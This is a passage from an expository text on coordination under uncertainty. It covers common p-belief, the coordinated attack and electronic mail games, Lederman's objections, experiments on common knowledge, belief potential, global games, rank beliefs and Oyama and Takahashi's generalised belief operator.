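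People's past behaviour may also matter. Suppose that Ann and Bob start by acting whenever their own condition holds, and then repeatedly revise their strategies by best response. Each revision can only remove cells from their strategies, until they reach the largest equilibrium. If they start by never acting, no revision changes anything. With q = 0.8, they also stay where they are if they start by acting only on "good", even though they could act on "fair" as well.

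Risk dominance can favour staying out even when acting together is an equilibrium. Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium robust if similar behaviour remains possible in every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones, whatever information people have. They show that when a two-person, two-action game has two pure-strategy equilibria, only the risk-dominant one is robust, apart from borderline cases. In the coordination game, the robust equilibrium is to act if q is below 1/2 and to stay out if q is above 1/2. For larger groups, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, replace risk dominance with a condition on whether a single function can represent everyone's incentives to act. *Incomplete Information Robustness* leaves open whether the condition is still necessary when the original game already involves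 private information.

With q = 0.8, robustness favours staying out, even though Ann and Bob can act together 70% of the time and would both gain by it. But robustness is a test across every possible information structure. If Ann and Bob know that their signals follow the probabilities in the table, it is hard to see why they should give up a profitable equilibrium because it would fail under some other structure.

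Experiments give some evidence on what people do. Krafft and colleagues tested the equilibrium rule directly against the data of Thomas and colleagues. In the experiment, a butcher and a baker could each earn a safe 1 alone, or try to make hot dogs together, which paid each of them 1.1 if both tried and nothing to someone who tried alone. The threshold was therefore 1/1.1, or about 0.91. All participants learned that the price of hot dogs was high enough, but they received different information about what their partner knew:

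- In the private condition, they learned nothing about their partner's knowledge.
- In the secondary condition, they learned that their partner knew the price but did not know that they knew it too.
- The tertiary condition added one more level, so that the partner also knew that they knew the price, but not that they were aware of this.
- In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to both.

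Under the equilibrium rule, a person tries exactly when they q-believe that there is common q-belief in the high price. This rule's predictions were too extreme. People tried rarely in the private condition and often after the public announcement, but they tried at similar, intermediate rates in the secondary and tertiary conditions. In the best-fitting model, the chance of trying equals the perceived level of common p-belief. This explains the similar rates in the secondary and tertiary conditions, because the weakest belief in the whole hierarchy is equally strong in both.

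Krafft and colleagues call these results only suggestive, because they had little data and no separate test set, and a model with limited levels of reasoning came a fairly close second. Thomas and colleagues' two-person experiments are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Changing the payoffs did not noticeably change how often people tried to coordinate, although the size of C^q E depends on the payoffs through q. People seem to respond to how nearly public a fact is, perhaps without adjusting for how much confidence their own payoffs require.

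## Lost messages: the coordinated attack and the electronic mail game

The coordinated attack problem shows that when messages might not arrive, confirmations can never produce common knowledge. The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the problem in 1978, and Halpern and Moses used it in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990) to study what the processors in a network can know about one another.

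Two divisions of an army occupy hills on either side of a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals, Ann and Bob, have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost or captured. Suppose that every trip tonight succeeds. Ann sends "Let's attack at dawn", and Bob receives it. Ann won't attack until she knows that he has, so he sends a confirmation. Bob knows that she is waiting for it, so he won't attack until he knows that she has received it, and Ann has to send a confirmation of her own. The same reasoning applies to each later confirmation, so no number of them is enough.

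Halpern and Moses prove this for every scheme of messages. Suppose some scheme guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone. If no message arrives, Bob doesn't know to attack, so neither general attacks. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that the generals attack after k + 1. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it hadn't. Since neither general attacks alone, both would then have attacked after only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption.

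Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. The first lets Bob know what Ann wants, and his confirmation lets Ann know that he knows. But if the generals are guaranteed never to attack alone, they must have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

### Generals who follow orders

Morris and Shin consider what happens if the attack needs to succeed only with high probability. In their version, the enemy is prepared with probability δ, in which case any attack fails. Ann learns whether the enemy is prepared, but Bob does not. If the enemy is unprepared, Ann sends a message, Bob confirms it, Ann confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost independently with probability ε, and a lost message ends the exchange. In state (n, m), Ann has sent n messages and Bob has sent m. The last column of the table uses δ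 = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| State | Enemy | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | prepared | δ | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | unprepared | (1−δ)ε | 0.0090 |
| (1, 1) | unprepared | (1−δ)(1−ε)ε | 0.0089 |
| (2, 1) | unprepared | (1−δ)(1−ε)²ε | 0.0088 |
| … | … | … | … |

Each general knows only how many messages they have sent. If Ann has sent one message and heard nothing, she can't tell whether her message got lost, (1, 0), or Bob's confirmation did, (1, 1). The generals' payoffs are the same as before, with a loss of M = 9 from a failed attack, so a general needs to be 90% sure that the attack will succeed in order to attack.

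Suppose first that a commander gives both generals their rules in advance and they obey. The commander tells Ann to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and Bob to attack if he has received at least one message. They then attack together with probability (1−δ)(1−ε), which is 0.891, and Ann attacks alone with probability 0.009. The commander counts a failed attack as a loss of M, so the average payoff is (1−δ)(1−(M+1)ε) = 0.81, compared with 0.9 under perfect communication.

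If Ann waited for a confirmation, the average payoff would fall slightly, to 0.802, because Bob, instead of Ann, would sometimes attack alone. If Bob attacked even without receiving a message, it would fall to 1−(M+1)δ = 0. Morris and Shin find that the commander's original rules are the best if ε is small enough. These rules use only the first message, and their payoff approaches that of perfect communication as ε approaches 0.

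They conclude that processors that simply follow their instructions can coordinate with high probability without any strong form of approximate common knowledge. Computer scientists have other reasons to study such forms, since they usually want a system to meet some minimum standard in every case, not just do well on average.

### Generals who decide for themselves

Now suppose that Ann and Bob each decide at dawn, in their own interest. Rubinstein (1989) analysed this situation in *The Electronic Mail Game*, with computers in place of messengers. Two players have to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers automatically confirm every message until a message gets lost. Morris and Shin's generals face the same problem.

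Ann stays put if she knows that the enemy is prepared. If Bob has received nothing, he gives probability δ/(δ + (1−δ)ε) = 0.917 to the enemy being prepared, so he stays put too. Now suppose Ann has sent one message and heard nothing. The probability that her own message got lost is

(1−δ)ε / ((1−δ)ε + (1−δ)(1−ε)ε) = 1/(2−ε),

or 0.503. This is slightly above one half, because Bob's confirmation can only get lost if her message arrived first. So she gives a probability of at most 0.497 to Bob attacking, and she stays put, even though she knows that the enemy is unprepared. Bob is in the same position if he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing. He gives probability 0.503 to Ann not having received it, in which case she stays put. The same reasoning applies to two messages, then to three, and so on. Iterated deletion of dominated strategies leaves both generals never attacking, however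 many messages arrive.

Making the messengers more reliable doesn't help. Fewer messages get lost, but a general who gets no reply still knows only that either their own message or the reply was lost, not which. As ε falls, the probability that it was their own message falls towards one half but never reaches it.

The result depends on M. If ε is below δ and M is at least 1, attacking is eliminated at every message count. With M = 0.9, the threshold is 0.474, which is below Ann's 0.497, and there is an equilibrium in which both attack as soon as the first message arrives. When M rises from 0.9 to 1, the highest probability of a joint attack in any equilibrium therefore drops from 0.891 to 0.

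The commander's rules require Ann to attack after sending one unconfirmed message, and she then loses about 4 on average. As in the three-signal example, a general who decides alone ignores the other's loss. If both generals lost 9 whenever only one attacked, the threshold would be 9/19, or 0.474, and both could attack in equilibrium as soon as the first message arrived. The same holds for any shared loss M, as long as ε is at most 1/(M+1).

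### Many levels of knowledge, little common belief

Let E be the event that the enemy is unprepared. If E holds, an average of (1−ε)/ε = 99 messages arrive before one gets lost. After k deliveries, "everyone knows that everyone knows … E" holds to exactly k levels. So the generals usually have dozens of levels of knowledge.

To find the common p-belief, let F be the event that at least one message has arrived. Whenever F holds, both generals know E. Bob is also certain of F, since he received the message. Ann is certain of F if she has had a confirmation, and otherwise gives it a probability of

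1 − 1/(2−ε) = (1−ε)/(2−ε).

So F is p-evident for p up to (1−ε)/(2−ε), and for these p, E is common p-belief whenever the first message arrives. For any higher p, the second level of common p-belief excludes the states where Ann has sent only one message. The third then excludes those where Bob has sent only one, the fourth those where Ann has sent only two, and so on until no state is left. The generals can therefore have common p-belief of E only for p up to (1−ε)/(2−ε), or 0.497, however many messages arrive. By the theorem on the largest event, they can attack together only if their threshold is no higher than this.

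Iterated p-belief doesn't help here, because a chain that fails at one message count also fails at every lower count. Believing the chains separately is therefore no easier than believing them together. In Morris's construction with numbered signals, by contrast, each chain failed at a single signal.

The number of levels of knowledge measures how many steps separate the actual state from one where the enemy is prepared. Common p-belief depends on how probable the generals consider each step. When the exchange ends, each general gives probability 0.503 to the other having sent the lower of the two possible numbers of messages. Someone who needs to be 90% sure can't disregard a step that probable, and each step remains that probable however many there are.

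The generals do much better if Ann sends a single message and Bob doesn't reply. If the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has, and Ann gives this a probability of 1−ε. With ε = 0.01, E is then common 0.99-belief, although the generals have only one level of knowledge, since Ann doesn't know that Bob knows. If ε is at most 1/(M+1), there is an equilibrium in which Ann attacks when the enemy is unprepared and Bob attacks when he gets the message. With M = 9 and ε = 0.01, they attack together with probability 0.891, the same as under the commander's rules. Adding automatic confirmations lowers the common belief from 0.99 to 0.497 and makes the attack impossible.

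Limiting the number of confirmations also makes a coordinated attack possible again. Suppose Bob confirms Ann's message and the exchange then stops. If both messages arrive, Ann is certain that both did, and Bob gives this probability 0.99. They can therefore attack together with probability (1−δ)(1−ε)², or 0.882. Rubinstein noticed that a limit changes the result, and Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later argued that this makes the game unlike ordinary communication.

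Morris and Shin agree that generals who used the endless protocol would be "exceptionally foolish". They think the problem matters where people can't choose how they get their information, such as when two people each receive a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. Morris (2002, *Faulty Communication*) finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically. The result also extends to groups of more than two people who hold public meetings but never all meet at once, and perhaps to players who decide whether to communicate.

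### Messages that always arrive, but not at a known time

Uncertainty about timing can prevent coordination even if every message arrives. In an example that Morris and Shin adapt from Halpern and Moses, a message takes either no time or one second, each with probability 1/2, and the generals have no synchronised clocks. One second after sending the message, Ann knows that Bob has it. But Bob may have only just received it, and for all he knows it took no time, so Ann must wait another second to know that he knows that she knows he has it. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so the generals never reach common knowledge.

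Generals who follow orders can ignore the problem. Ann attacks when she sends the message, Bob attacks when he receives it, and Ann attacks alone for at most one second. Now suppose each general decides independently. Each earns 1 per second while both attack and loses M > 1 per second while attacking alone. Ann plans to attack x seconds after sending the message, and Bob plans to attack y seconds after receiving it.

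- Suppose Ann expects Bob to wait y seconds. When y seconds have passed since she sent the message, she thinks it equally likely that he is attacking and that he will wait another second. Attacking during that second would bring her (1−M)/2 on average, which is negative, so she waits until y + 1.
- Suppose Bob expects Ann to wait x seconds. When x − 1 seconds have passed since he got the message, he likewise thinks it equally likely that she is attacking and that she will wait another second. So he waits until x.

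In equilibrium, x would have to equal y + 1 and y would have to equal x, which is impossible, so neither ever attacks.

Morris (2014), in *Coordination, timing and common knowledge*, argues that such delays act much like missing information in games where everyone moves at once. The 2013 working paper of the same title calls an event "effectively known" to a player who knew it when they last had a chance to change their behaviour. In many economic models, people can't all change their behaviour at the same moment, and Morris traces the results of these models to a lack of effective common knowledge of the time.

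Some theorists blame the problem with delays on the definition of common knowledge. Under the usual definition, people can only gain common knowledge of something simultaneously, and in real life no two people ever learn anything at exactly the same instant. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses point out that, under this definition, variable internet delays prevent the participants in a video meeting from ever gaining common knowledge of what anyone said.

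Their own definition ties each person's knowledge to an event in that person's life, and these events can happen at different times. Suppose Ann sends Bob a note by a pigeon that always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours. When she sends it, Ann knows that Bob will know its content when he receives it. When he receives it, Bob knows that Ann knew this when she sent it, and so on. Under this definition, the content is common knowledge between Ann as she sends the note and Bob as he receives it.

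The new definition is useful when people have to act by a deadline. Suppose two generals plan to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends the other an emissary, who is sure to arrive within two hours. The sender can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the other general can start when the emissary arrives, even though they do not have common knowledge in the usual sense in time. If failure is only finitely bad, common p-belief, defined in the same new way, takes the place of common knowledge.

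In the one-second example, the content of Ann's message is also common knowledge in the new sense, but she and Bob still never attack, because their payoffs depend on attacking at the same moment. The new definition doesn't change the result for lost messages either. When Ann sends a message, she can't know that Bob will ever receive it, and Gonczarowski and Moses agree that the players of the electronic mail game have nothing that should count as common knowledge. They contrast their definition with one that Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern published in 2023, in which each person, if and when they act, believes a fact, believes that the other believes it if and when they act, and so on. Common belief of that kind can arise in the electronic mail game.

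### Do the generals have to think each other rational?

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, finds it absurd that sensible generals would hold off attacking after exchanging seventeen messages. He imagines Ann reasoning that Bob has already received three messages, that anyone sensible would attack after three, and that she should therefore attack too. She can admit that they have no common knowledge and still find this reasoning convincing.

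Lederman argues that the mistake is to assume that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. In his version of the coordinated attack, a rational general attacks only if they believe that the other will. Suppose that both generals are rational, that each believes they are attacking whenever they attack, and that the generals commonly believe all this. Lederman shows that they then attack together only if they commonly believe that they are attacking. This no longer follows if they have only finitely many levels of belief in each other's rationality.

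His version of the electronic mail game shows how a doubt about rationality can help. A fair coin decides whether a risky action can succeed, and if it can, Ann's machine sends Bob's a message. The risky action has a payoff of 1 if it can succeed and both players choose it, and −2 otherwise. The safe action always has a payoff of 0, so the threshold is 2/3. Each message is lost with probability 0.1.

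Suppose Bob gives probability 0.6 to Ann being reckless. A reckless Ann takes the risky action after her machine has sent a single message, even though her expected payoff is negative. A sensible Ann waits until it has sent two. Bob's machine has received one message and sent one reply. He gives probability 10/19 to Ann's machine having sent one message and 9/19 to its having sent two. The probability that she takes the risky action is therefore

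0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 0.79.

This is above 2/3, so the risky action is rational for Bob, with an expected payoff of 7/19. If a sensible Ann gives probability 0.6 to Bob thinking this way, she can rationally take the risky action after two messages. We can extend the chain so that both players are rational and have any finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality.

Lederman's solution can place the doubt many levels up, where it may seem harmless, but the doubt has to be large, however high it is placed. At each link in the chain, a player must assign a probability of at least 11/30 (about 0.37) to the other player taking the risky action one message sooner than they otherwise would. With the generals' loss of 9 and messages that fail only 1% of the time, the minimum rises to 0.80.

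We could restore the paradox by stipulating that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Lederman replies that the result would then not be paradoxical. We have the intuition that attacking after a few messages can make sense, but not about people with common belief in rationality, since we never meet any. He compares the assumption to treating objects as points in physics, which simplifies calculations and often gives the right answer but doesn't show that bridges have no length.

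This objection does not affect the theorem about the largest event, since endless rounds of deletion only make sense for players who expect each other to be rational at every level. It does challenge the idea that people need something close to common knowledge to act together. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) goes further and argues that people lack even approximate common knowledge. He thinks they coordinate by relying on their experience of what others did in similar situations. Richmond Thomason regards objections of this kind as a form of scepticism about knowledge, which calls for a philosophical rather than a technical answer.

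Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, takes a more favourable view of the electronic mail game. He argues that such puzzles help to explain how people coordinate under uncertainty and what communication does for them, though he grants that the puzzles may seem far from practical concerns.

### What people do

In experiments with games like this one, people often take the risky action after only a few messages. Lederman cites several such studies, including *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), whose butcher and baker appeared in the previous section.

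If everyone had followed the logic of the electronic mail game, nobody would have taken the risk without the loudspeaker announcement. To explain why people did, and at similar rates in the secondary and tertiary conditions, Krafft and colleagues had to decide what participants would assume about the messenger boy. In their model, he visits each merchant with probability 1/2, and tells a merchant he visits about his other plans with probability 1/2. The price of hot dogs is high with probability 0.25. These assumptions give the following chances that a participant tries to make hot dogs:

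| Model | Private | Secondary | Tertiary | Loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance equals the level of common p-belief | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best response, one level of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance based on three levels of reasoning | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 1 |

The second model fits best. In the secondary condition, the partner gives probability 1/2 to the participant having heard the price. In the tertiary condition, the partner knows that the participant has heard it, but gives probability 1/2 to the participant knowing that the partner has heard it too. The doubt is one level higher but the same size, so the level of common p-belief is the same in both conditions.

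The result for the private condition is less impressive. The model's 0.25 is the probability that Krafft and colleagues assigned to a high price, and they chose that value because it fitted the data better than 0.5. With 0.5, the model would have given the same probability in all three conditions without a loudspeaker. They also chose the interpretation of the private condition that fitted the data better.

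They then tested whether the model could help a computer program coordinate with the participants. The program assumed that people follow the common p-belief model and chose its best response. In simulations based on the experimental data, it did well at both low and high thresholds, and did worse than always playing safe only when the threshold was very high. Simpler programs did well only at low thresholds or only at high ones. One that took the risk whenever it knew that the price was high did well at low thresholds, and one that took the risk only when it knew that both sides knew this did well at high thresholds. The simulations assumed that people would behave the same way whatever the payoffs were.

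Lederman doubts that experiments like these show that people represent common knowledge. He thinks people might just respond to how public information is, in the ordinary sense of the word. An announcement over a loudspeaker is both common knowledge and public in that sense, so comparing it with private messages can't separate the two explanations.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested whether people can tell common knowledge from a finite number of levels of shared knowledge. In three experiments with 802 participants, pairs played a coordination game with imperfect information. Participants often tried to coordinate even when they shared very few levels of knowledge, despite large penalties for failure. This lends some support to the idea that people attack after a few messages because they haven't thought through what the other person knows,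 an explanation Lederman considers but thinks incomplete.

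## How a small doubt spreads

In the electronic mail game, Bob stays put when he has heard nothing, which gives Ann a reason to stay put at the next message count, and so on without end. So far we have described such chains by what people must believe to act. Describing them by the situations in which people are too cautious to act shows more directly how far a doubt spreads and how small it can be at the start.

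### Caution as the complement of belief

Person i fails to q-believe F exactly when i gives F a probability below q, and therefore gives the complement of F a probability above 1−q. For example, a general who needs to be 90% sure that the other will attack will hold back if their doubt is above 10%.

In the coordination game, each person first stays out wherever their own condition fails. In each later round, a person also stays out at any cell where they give probability above 1−q to the other staying out. Each round removes the same states as one level of common q-belief, so C^q E is the set of states where neither person ever stays out.

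In the example with three signals, the doubt is 1/6 for someone who sees "fair" and 1/9 for someone who sees "good". If q is 0.85, caution therefore spreads from "bad" to "fair" and stops there. If q is 0.9, it also reaches "good".

Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, use this duality for games in which any number of people choose between two actions and gain more from acting when more of the others act. They apply the belief operator to the complement of each person's event and then take complements again. The result is the set of people who strictly prefer to stay out when they expect others to stay out on the original events. Repeating this step reproduces the deletion of dominated strategies. They use this to prove that acting survives deletion exactly where a person believes, in the sense that fits the payoffs, that there is common belief.

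Acting can spread in the same way. If some people are certain to act in some states, anyone who gives this a probability above q will act too. The choice that requires less confidence spreads more easily. When q is 0.9, a doubt above 10% is enough to make someone hold back, but they must be more than 90% sure that others will act before they act too.

### Belief potential

Shin and colleagues introduced the belief potential of an event to measure how strongly it can affect beliefs elsewhere. Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Strategic Implications of (Non-)Common Priors I*, define it by an operator that enlarges an event F:

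H₁ᵖF = F ∪ B₁ᵖB₂ᵖF.

We start with E, add the states where Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes E, and repeat the step with the enlarged event. If this process eventually covers every state, then at every state outside E some chain of the form "Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes that Ann … E" holds. The belief potential of E is the highest p, or the limit of such values, for which the process covers every state both when the chains begin with Ann and when they begin with Bob.

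The main result is about a p-dominant action profile, in which each person should play their part if they are more than p sure that the other will. Suppose each person has an event on which their part is best whatever the other does, and can always tell whether their own event holds. Let E be the event that at least one of these holds. If p is below the belief potential of E, the only strategies that survive iterated deletion have both people playing the profile in every state.

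For example, suppose the state is k with probability ε(1−ε)ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …. Ann learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the state, and Bob learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it. When Bob learns that the state is 0 or 1, he gives 0 a probability of 1/(2−ε). When Ann learns that it is 1 or 2, she gives 1 the same probability, and at every later step the lower of the two numbers again gets this probability. The belief potential of {0} is therefore 1/(2−ε), which is above one half however small ε is.

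Suppose Ann and Bob choose among the three cafés from the earlier example, with thresholds 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4, and let ε be 0.01. When the number is 0, Ann has a voucher that makes the first café her best choice wherever Bob goes. When Bob hears "0 or 1", he is 50.3% sure that she has the voucher, which is more than the 1/3 he needs, so he goes to the first café. Ann therefore goes there when she hears "1 or 2", and the same reasoning applies to every higher number. So they always meet at the first café, even though Ann has the voucher only 1% of the time. If the voucher were for the second café, this reasoning would stop at Bob, because 50.3% is less than the 2/3 he would need.

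The electronic mail game fits the same pattern. With ε = 0.01, the event that the enemy is prepared has a belief potential of 0.503. This is 1 minus 0.497, where 0.497 is the highest p for which the generals can have common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared.

Shin and colleagues also apply the idea to games in which no player has a dominant action in any state. They find that these games have fewer and simpler equilibria than one might expect.

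### How much the common prior limits contagion

The example with numbers is the most extreme possible. Suppose an event of probability ε is the union of an event that Ann can always recognise and one that Bob can. Oyama and Tercieux prove that, with two people and a common prior, the belief potential of such an event is at most 1/(2−ε), which is barely above one half when ε is small.

Chains of belief at a level p above 1/2 can still start from a rare event, but they cannot reach many states. If the event has probability ε, the event and the states these chains reach have a total probability of at most εp/(2p−1), which is 2ε at p = 2/3. At that level, if somebody holds a voucher for the second café 1% of the time, the voucher can make that café the only reasonable choice at most 2% of the time, whatever Ann and Bob learn about the state.

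This limits the probability of the affected states but not the number of steps in the chain. Oyama and Tercieux show that a rare event can have an influence of any strength below 1 at a state where everyone knows, to as many levels as we like, that the event has not occurred. Muhamet Yildiz had found in 2004 that any strict equilibrium is the only reasonable outcome under some beliefs very close to common knowledge of the payoffs. With a common prior, such beliefs must be rare when the equilibrium is not risk-dominant and the initial event is rare.

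Without a common prior, a rare event can have a large influence almost everywhere. Let r be the largest ratio between the prior probabilities that Ann and Bob give to the same state. The upper limit on the belief potential is r/(1+r−ε). With r = 3 and ε = 0.01 it is 0.752, and Oyama and Tercieux describe an information structure that attains it. In that structure, a 1% chance of a voucher would be enough to bring both Ann and Bob to the third café every time, even though its threshold is 3/4 and they like it least.

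### Two people on a circle

Kajii and Morris's example also shows how caution spreads. Ann and Bob each see a point on a circle of circumference 1, and the two points are at most ε apart.

Suppose a venture is viable unless someone's number is within 0.02 of 0.5. If ε is 0.01, it is viable more than 95% of the time. Let the threshold p be 0.9, so a person stays out if their doubt exceeds 0.1. Anyone whose number is within 0.02 of 0.5 stays out at once. If Ann's number is just outside this zone, she thinks there is almost a 50% chance that Bob's is inside it, so she stays out too. By the earlier calculation, each end of the zone moves outward by ε(2p−1) = 0.008 per round, so the zone covers the circle after 60 rounds.

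With ε = 0.0001, caution still spreads around the whole circle, but it takes about 6,000 rounds. If ε is 0, Ann and Bob each know the other's number exactly, so caution doesn't spread and they can act together 96% of the time.

A person at the edge of the zone gives probability 1/2 to the other being inside it, and that much doubt does not rule out p-belief if p is 1/2 or lower. Kajii and Morris's result about events that exclude an interval of shared numbers therefore requires p to be above 1/2.

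### Global games

Kajii and Morris connect this sensitivity to noise with work by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who in 1993 studied what they called global games. In these games, the payoffs can take many different values and each player observes them with a small error.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each invest in a project of quality s. Investing yields s if the other also invests and s−1 if not, while staying out yields 0. Each should invest if the probability that the other will invest is at least 1−s. If s is between 0 and 1 and both see s exactly, then both investing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out.

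Now suppose that s could lie anywhere in a wide range, with all values equally likely, and that each person sees s plus a small independent error. Someone whose estimate is below 0 stays out. Suppose deletion has ruled out investing for every estimate below some k, where k is less than 1/2. A person with an estimate just above k thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than theirs. They therefore think the other will invest with probability at most about 1/2, but they need a probability of about 1−k, which is more than 1/2, to invest themselves. So they stay out too, and the same argument rules out investing at higher and higher estimates until k reaches 1/2.

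The same reasoning works from the other end, starting with someone whose estimate is above 1, who invests whatever the other does. This gives people with slightly lower estimates a reason to invest, and investment spreads down to 1/2. Each person therefore invests if their estimate is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below. This is the risk-dominant action, since 1−s is below 1/2 exactly when s is above 1/2. If s is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, Ann and Bob both stay out, even though both know that investing together would earn them 0.4 each.

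On the circle the threshold was the same everywhere, so a single action took over. In the investment game the threshold falls as s rises, and the two actions spread towards each other until they meet. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, in games with two players and two actions, only one outcome survives iterated deletion of dominated strategies as the noise becomes small. Economists have since used the approach to study currency crises and bank runs.

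### Rank beliefs

The noise matters in this argument only because it makes each person think the other is equally likely to have a higher or lower expectation of s than they do. A person's rank belief is the probability they give to the other's expectation being lower than their own. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, prove that approximate common certainty of rank beliefs is enough to leave only one rationalizable action, meaning one that survives deletion. They argue that this condition explains the results on global games, whatever the source of people's beliefs.

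Their operator lets the required confidence vary with a person's own expectation of the state. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* gives a version for a large population in which investing in state s brings s − 1 plus the share of people who invest. A person who expects the state to be x should invest if they expect at least a share 1−x of the population to do so. For any group G defined by its members' beliefs, the operator keeps the members who expect at least a share 1−x of the population to be in G. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting with everyone, leaves exactly the people for whom investing is rationalizable. The same procedure with x in place of 1−x leaves those for whom staying out is rationalizable, so anyone it removes must invest.

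Suppose everyone in a group G has a rank belief within ε of 1/2 and expects at least a share 1−ε of the population to be in G. Then investing is the only rationalizable action for members who expect the state to be above 1/2 + 2ε, and staying out is the only one for those who expect it to be below 1/2 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, these limits are 0.6 and 0.4.

To see why, take the most optimistic member of G for whom staying out is still rationalizable, and let x be this person's expectation of the state. (A technical condition on G ensures that there is such a member.) For staying out to be a best response, this person must expect at least a share x of the population to stay out. They expect at most a share ε to be outside G. They also expect at most a share 1/2 + ε to be members of G who might stay out, because none of those members is more optimistic than this person. Hence x is at most 1/2 +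 2ε.

The proof needs no common prior and no assumption about the size of any noise. But it replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with near-common belief about rank beliefs. Morris (2019), in *Coordination and Incomplete Information*, calls this "a major but explicit common knowledge assumption". He recommends testing directly, in the laboratory or elsewhere, whether people have such rank beliefs, and treats the story about noisy signals as a metaphor.

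Good public information can make the condition fail. Suppose a public forecast puts s at 0.5, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1, and each person also has a private estimate with an independent error from the same distribution. Someone whose private estimate is 0.7 expects s to be 0.6, and assigns probability 0.79 to the other person having a lower private estimate. If the private errors have a standard deviation of only 0.01, this probability falls to 0.56, and it approaches 1/2 as they shrink further.

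In practice, private and public information may improve together. As Morris and Shin note in their 2007 paper, market prices reflect what traders know, so more accurate private information can make prices a more accurate public signal. So there may be several equilibria even when private information is very accurate.

The outcome can be unique even when rank beliefs differ from 1/2. In an example with a finite population, Morris and Shin show that the outcome is unique, apart from possible ties at one value of the state, if rank beliefs stay the same or fall as a person's signal rises. They compare this with a student who gets a high exam score and concludes that the exam was easy and that most others did even better.

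In the same example, investing costs c and returns 1 if at least a share m of the population invests. If people think they are equally likely to hold any rank in the population, someone on the borderline between investing and staying out expects the project to succeed with probability about 1−m, so they should invest if c + m is below 1 and stay out if it is above 1. With a cost of 0.3, everyone who might reasonably invest does so if the project needs 60% of the population, but if it needs 80%, people invest only where that is best regardless of what others do.

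### Incentives that depend on who else acts

Common **f**-belief, which describes incentives that a single probability cannot capture, comes from the generalised belief operator of Oyama and Takahashi. Oyama (2015), in *Generalized Belief Operator and the Impact of Small Probability Events*, sets it out step by step. Let fᵢ(S) be person i's gain from acting, compared with staying out, when S is the set of other people who act. Given an event Eⱼ for each person j, which j can always tell to hold or not, person i **f**-believes these events when two conditions are met:

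1. Eᵢ holds.
2. The expected value of fᵢ(S) is at least 0, where S is the set of others whose events hold.

Ordinary p-belief is the special case in which fᵢ is 1−p if all the others act and −p otherwise. The expected value of fᵢ is then the probability that all the others act, minus p. As with p-belief, repeating the operator gives common **f**-belief, which is the largest event on which everyone can act.

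Oyama and Takahashi ask when a high probability that the venture is viable guarantees a high probability of common **f**-belief, whatever information people have. The answer depends on whether the game has what they call a monotone potential. This is a function v that gives a number to every group of people, together with a positive weight λᵢ for each person, such that

fᵢ(S) ≥ λᵢ (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

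for every i and S. The guarantee requires a v that is higher for the full group than for any other.

We can apply this to the venture that Ann, Bob and Carol considered earlier, in which a participant gains 1 if at least one other person joins and otherwise makes a loss. If the loss is 1.5, we can set v to 0 for the empty group, −1.5 for one person, −0.5 for two and 0.5 for all three. The full group has the highest value, so the guarantee applies. Oyama's formula shows that if the venture is viable with probability 1−ε, common **f**-belief has probability at least 1−4ε. If the venture is viable 99% of the time, the three can act together at least 96% of the time.

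Ordinary p-belief would not reveal this, because the corresponding guarantee requires the three participants' thresholds to add up to less than 1. In the worst case, each participant needs to be 60% sure that *both* of the others will join, so the thresholds add up to 1.8.

With the original loss of 4, no such v exists. Oyama and Takahashi show that people can then have information under which the venture is almost always viable but there is never common **f**-belief. In their construction, an umpire draws a number m and puts the three people in a random order. Each person sees a signal equal to m plus their place in the order, but doesn't know their place. Those with the lowest signals stay out from the start, and those with successively higher signals then stay out too.

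Suppose that everyone with a lower signal than Ann's drops out. She thinks her signal is about equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three. If it is the lowest or middle, at least one other person may still join, and she can gain 1. If it is the highest, both of the others have dropped out and she loses 4. Her average gain is at most about (1 + 1 − 4)/3, which is negative, so she drops out too. With a loss of 1.5, this upper bound is positive, and caution doesn't spread in this way. Ann has a uniform rank belief, as in a global game, though other games may need an order that makes some ranks more likely than others.

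These results assume a common prior, two actions per person and gains that do not fall when more people act. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds for every information structure, while the theorem on rank beliefs applies only where people have near-common certainty of those beliefs. Oyama and Takahashi first proved that the potential is necessary for all but exceptional payoffs. They later removed this exception for the profiles in which everyone acts or nobody does, and found that the equivalence fails for profiles in which only some people act (Oyama and Takahashi 2024).

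## How close to common knowledge is close enough for equilibrium

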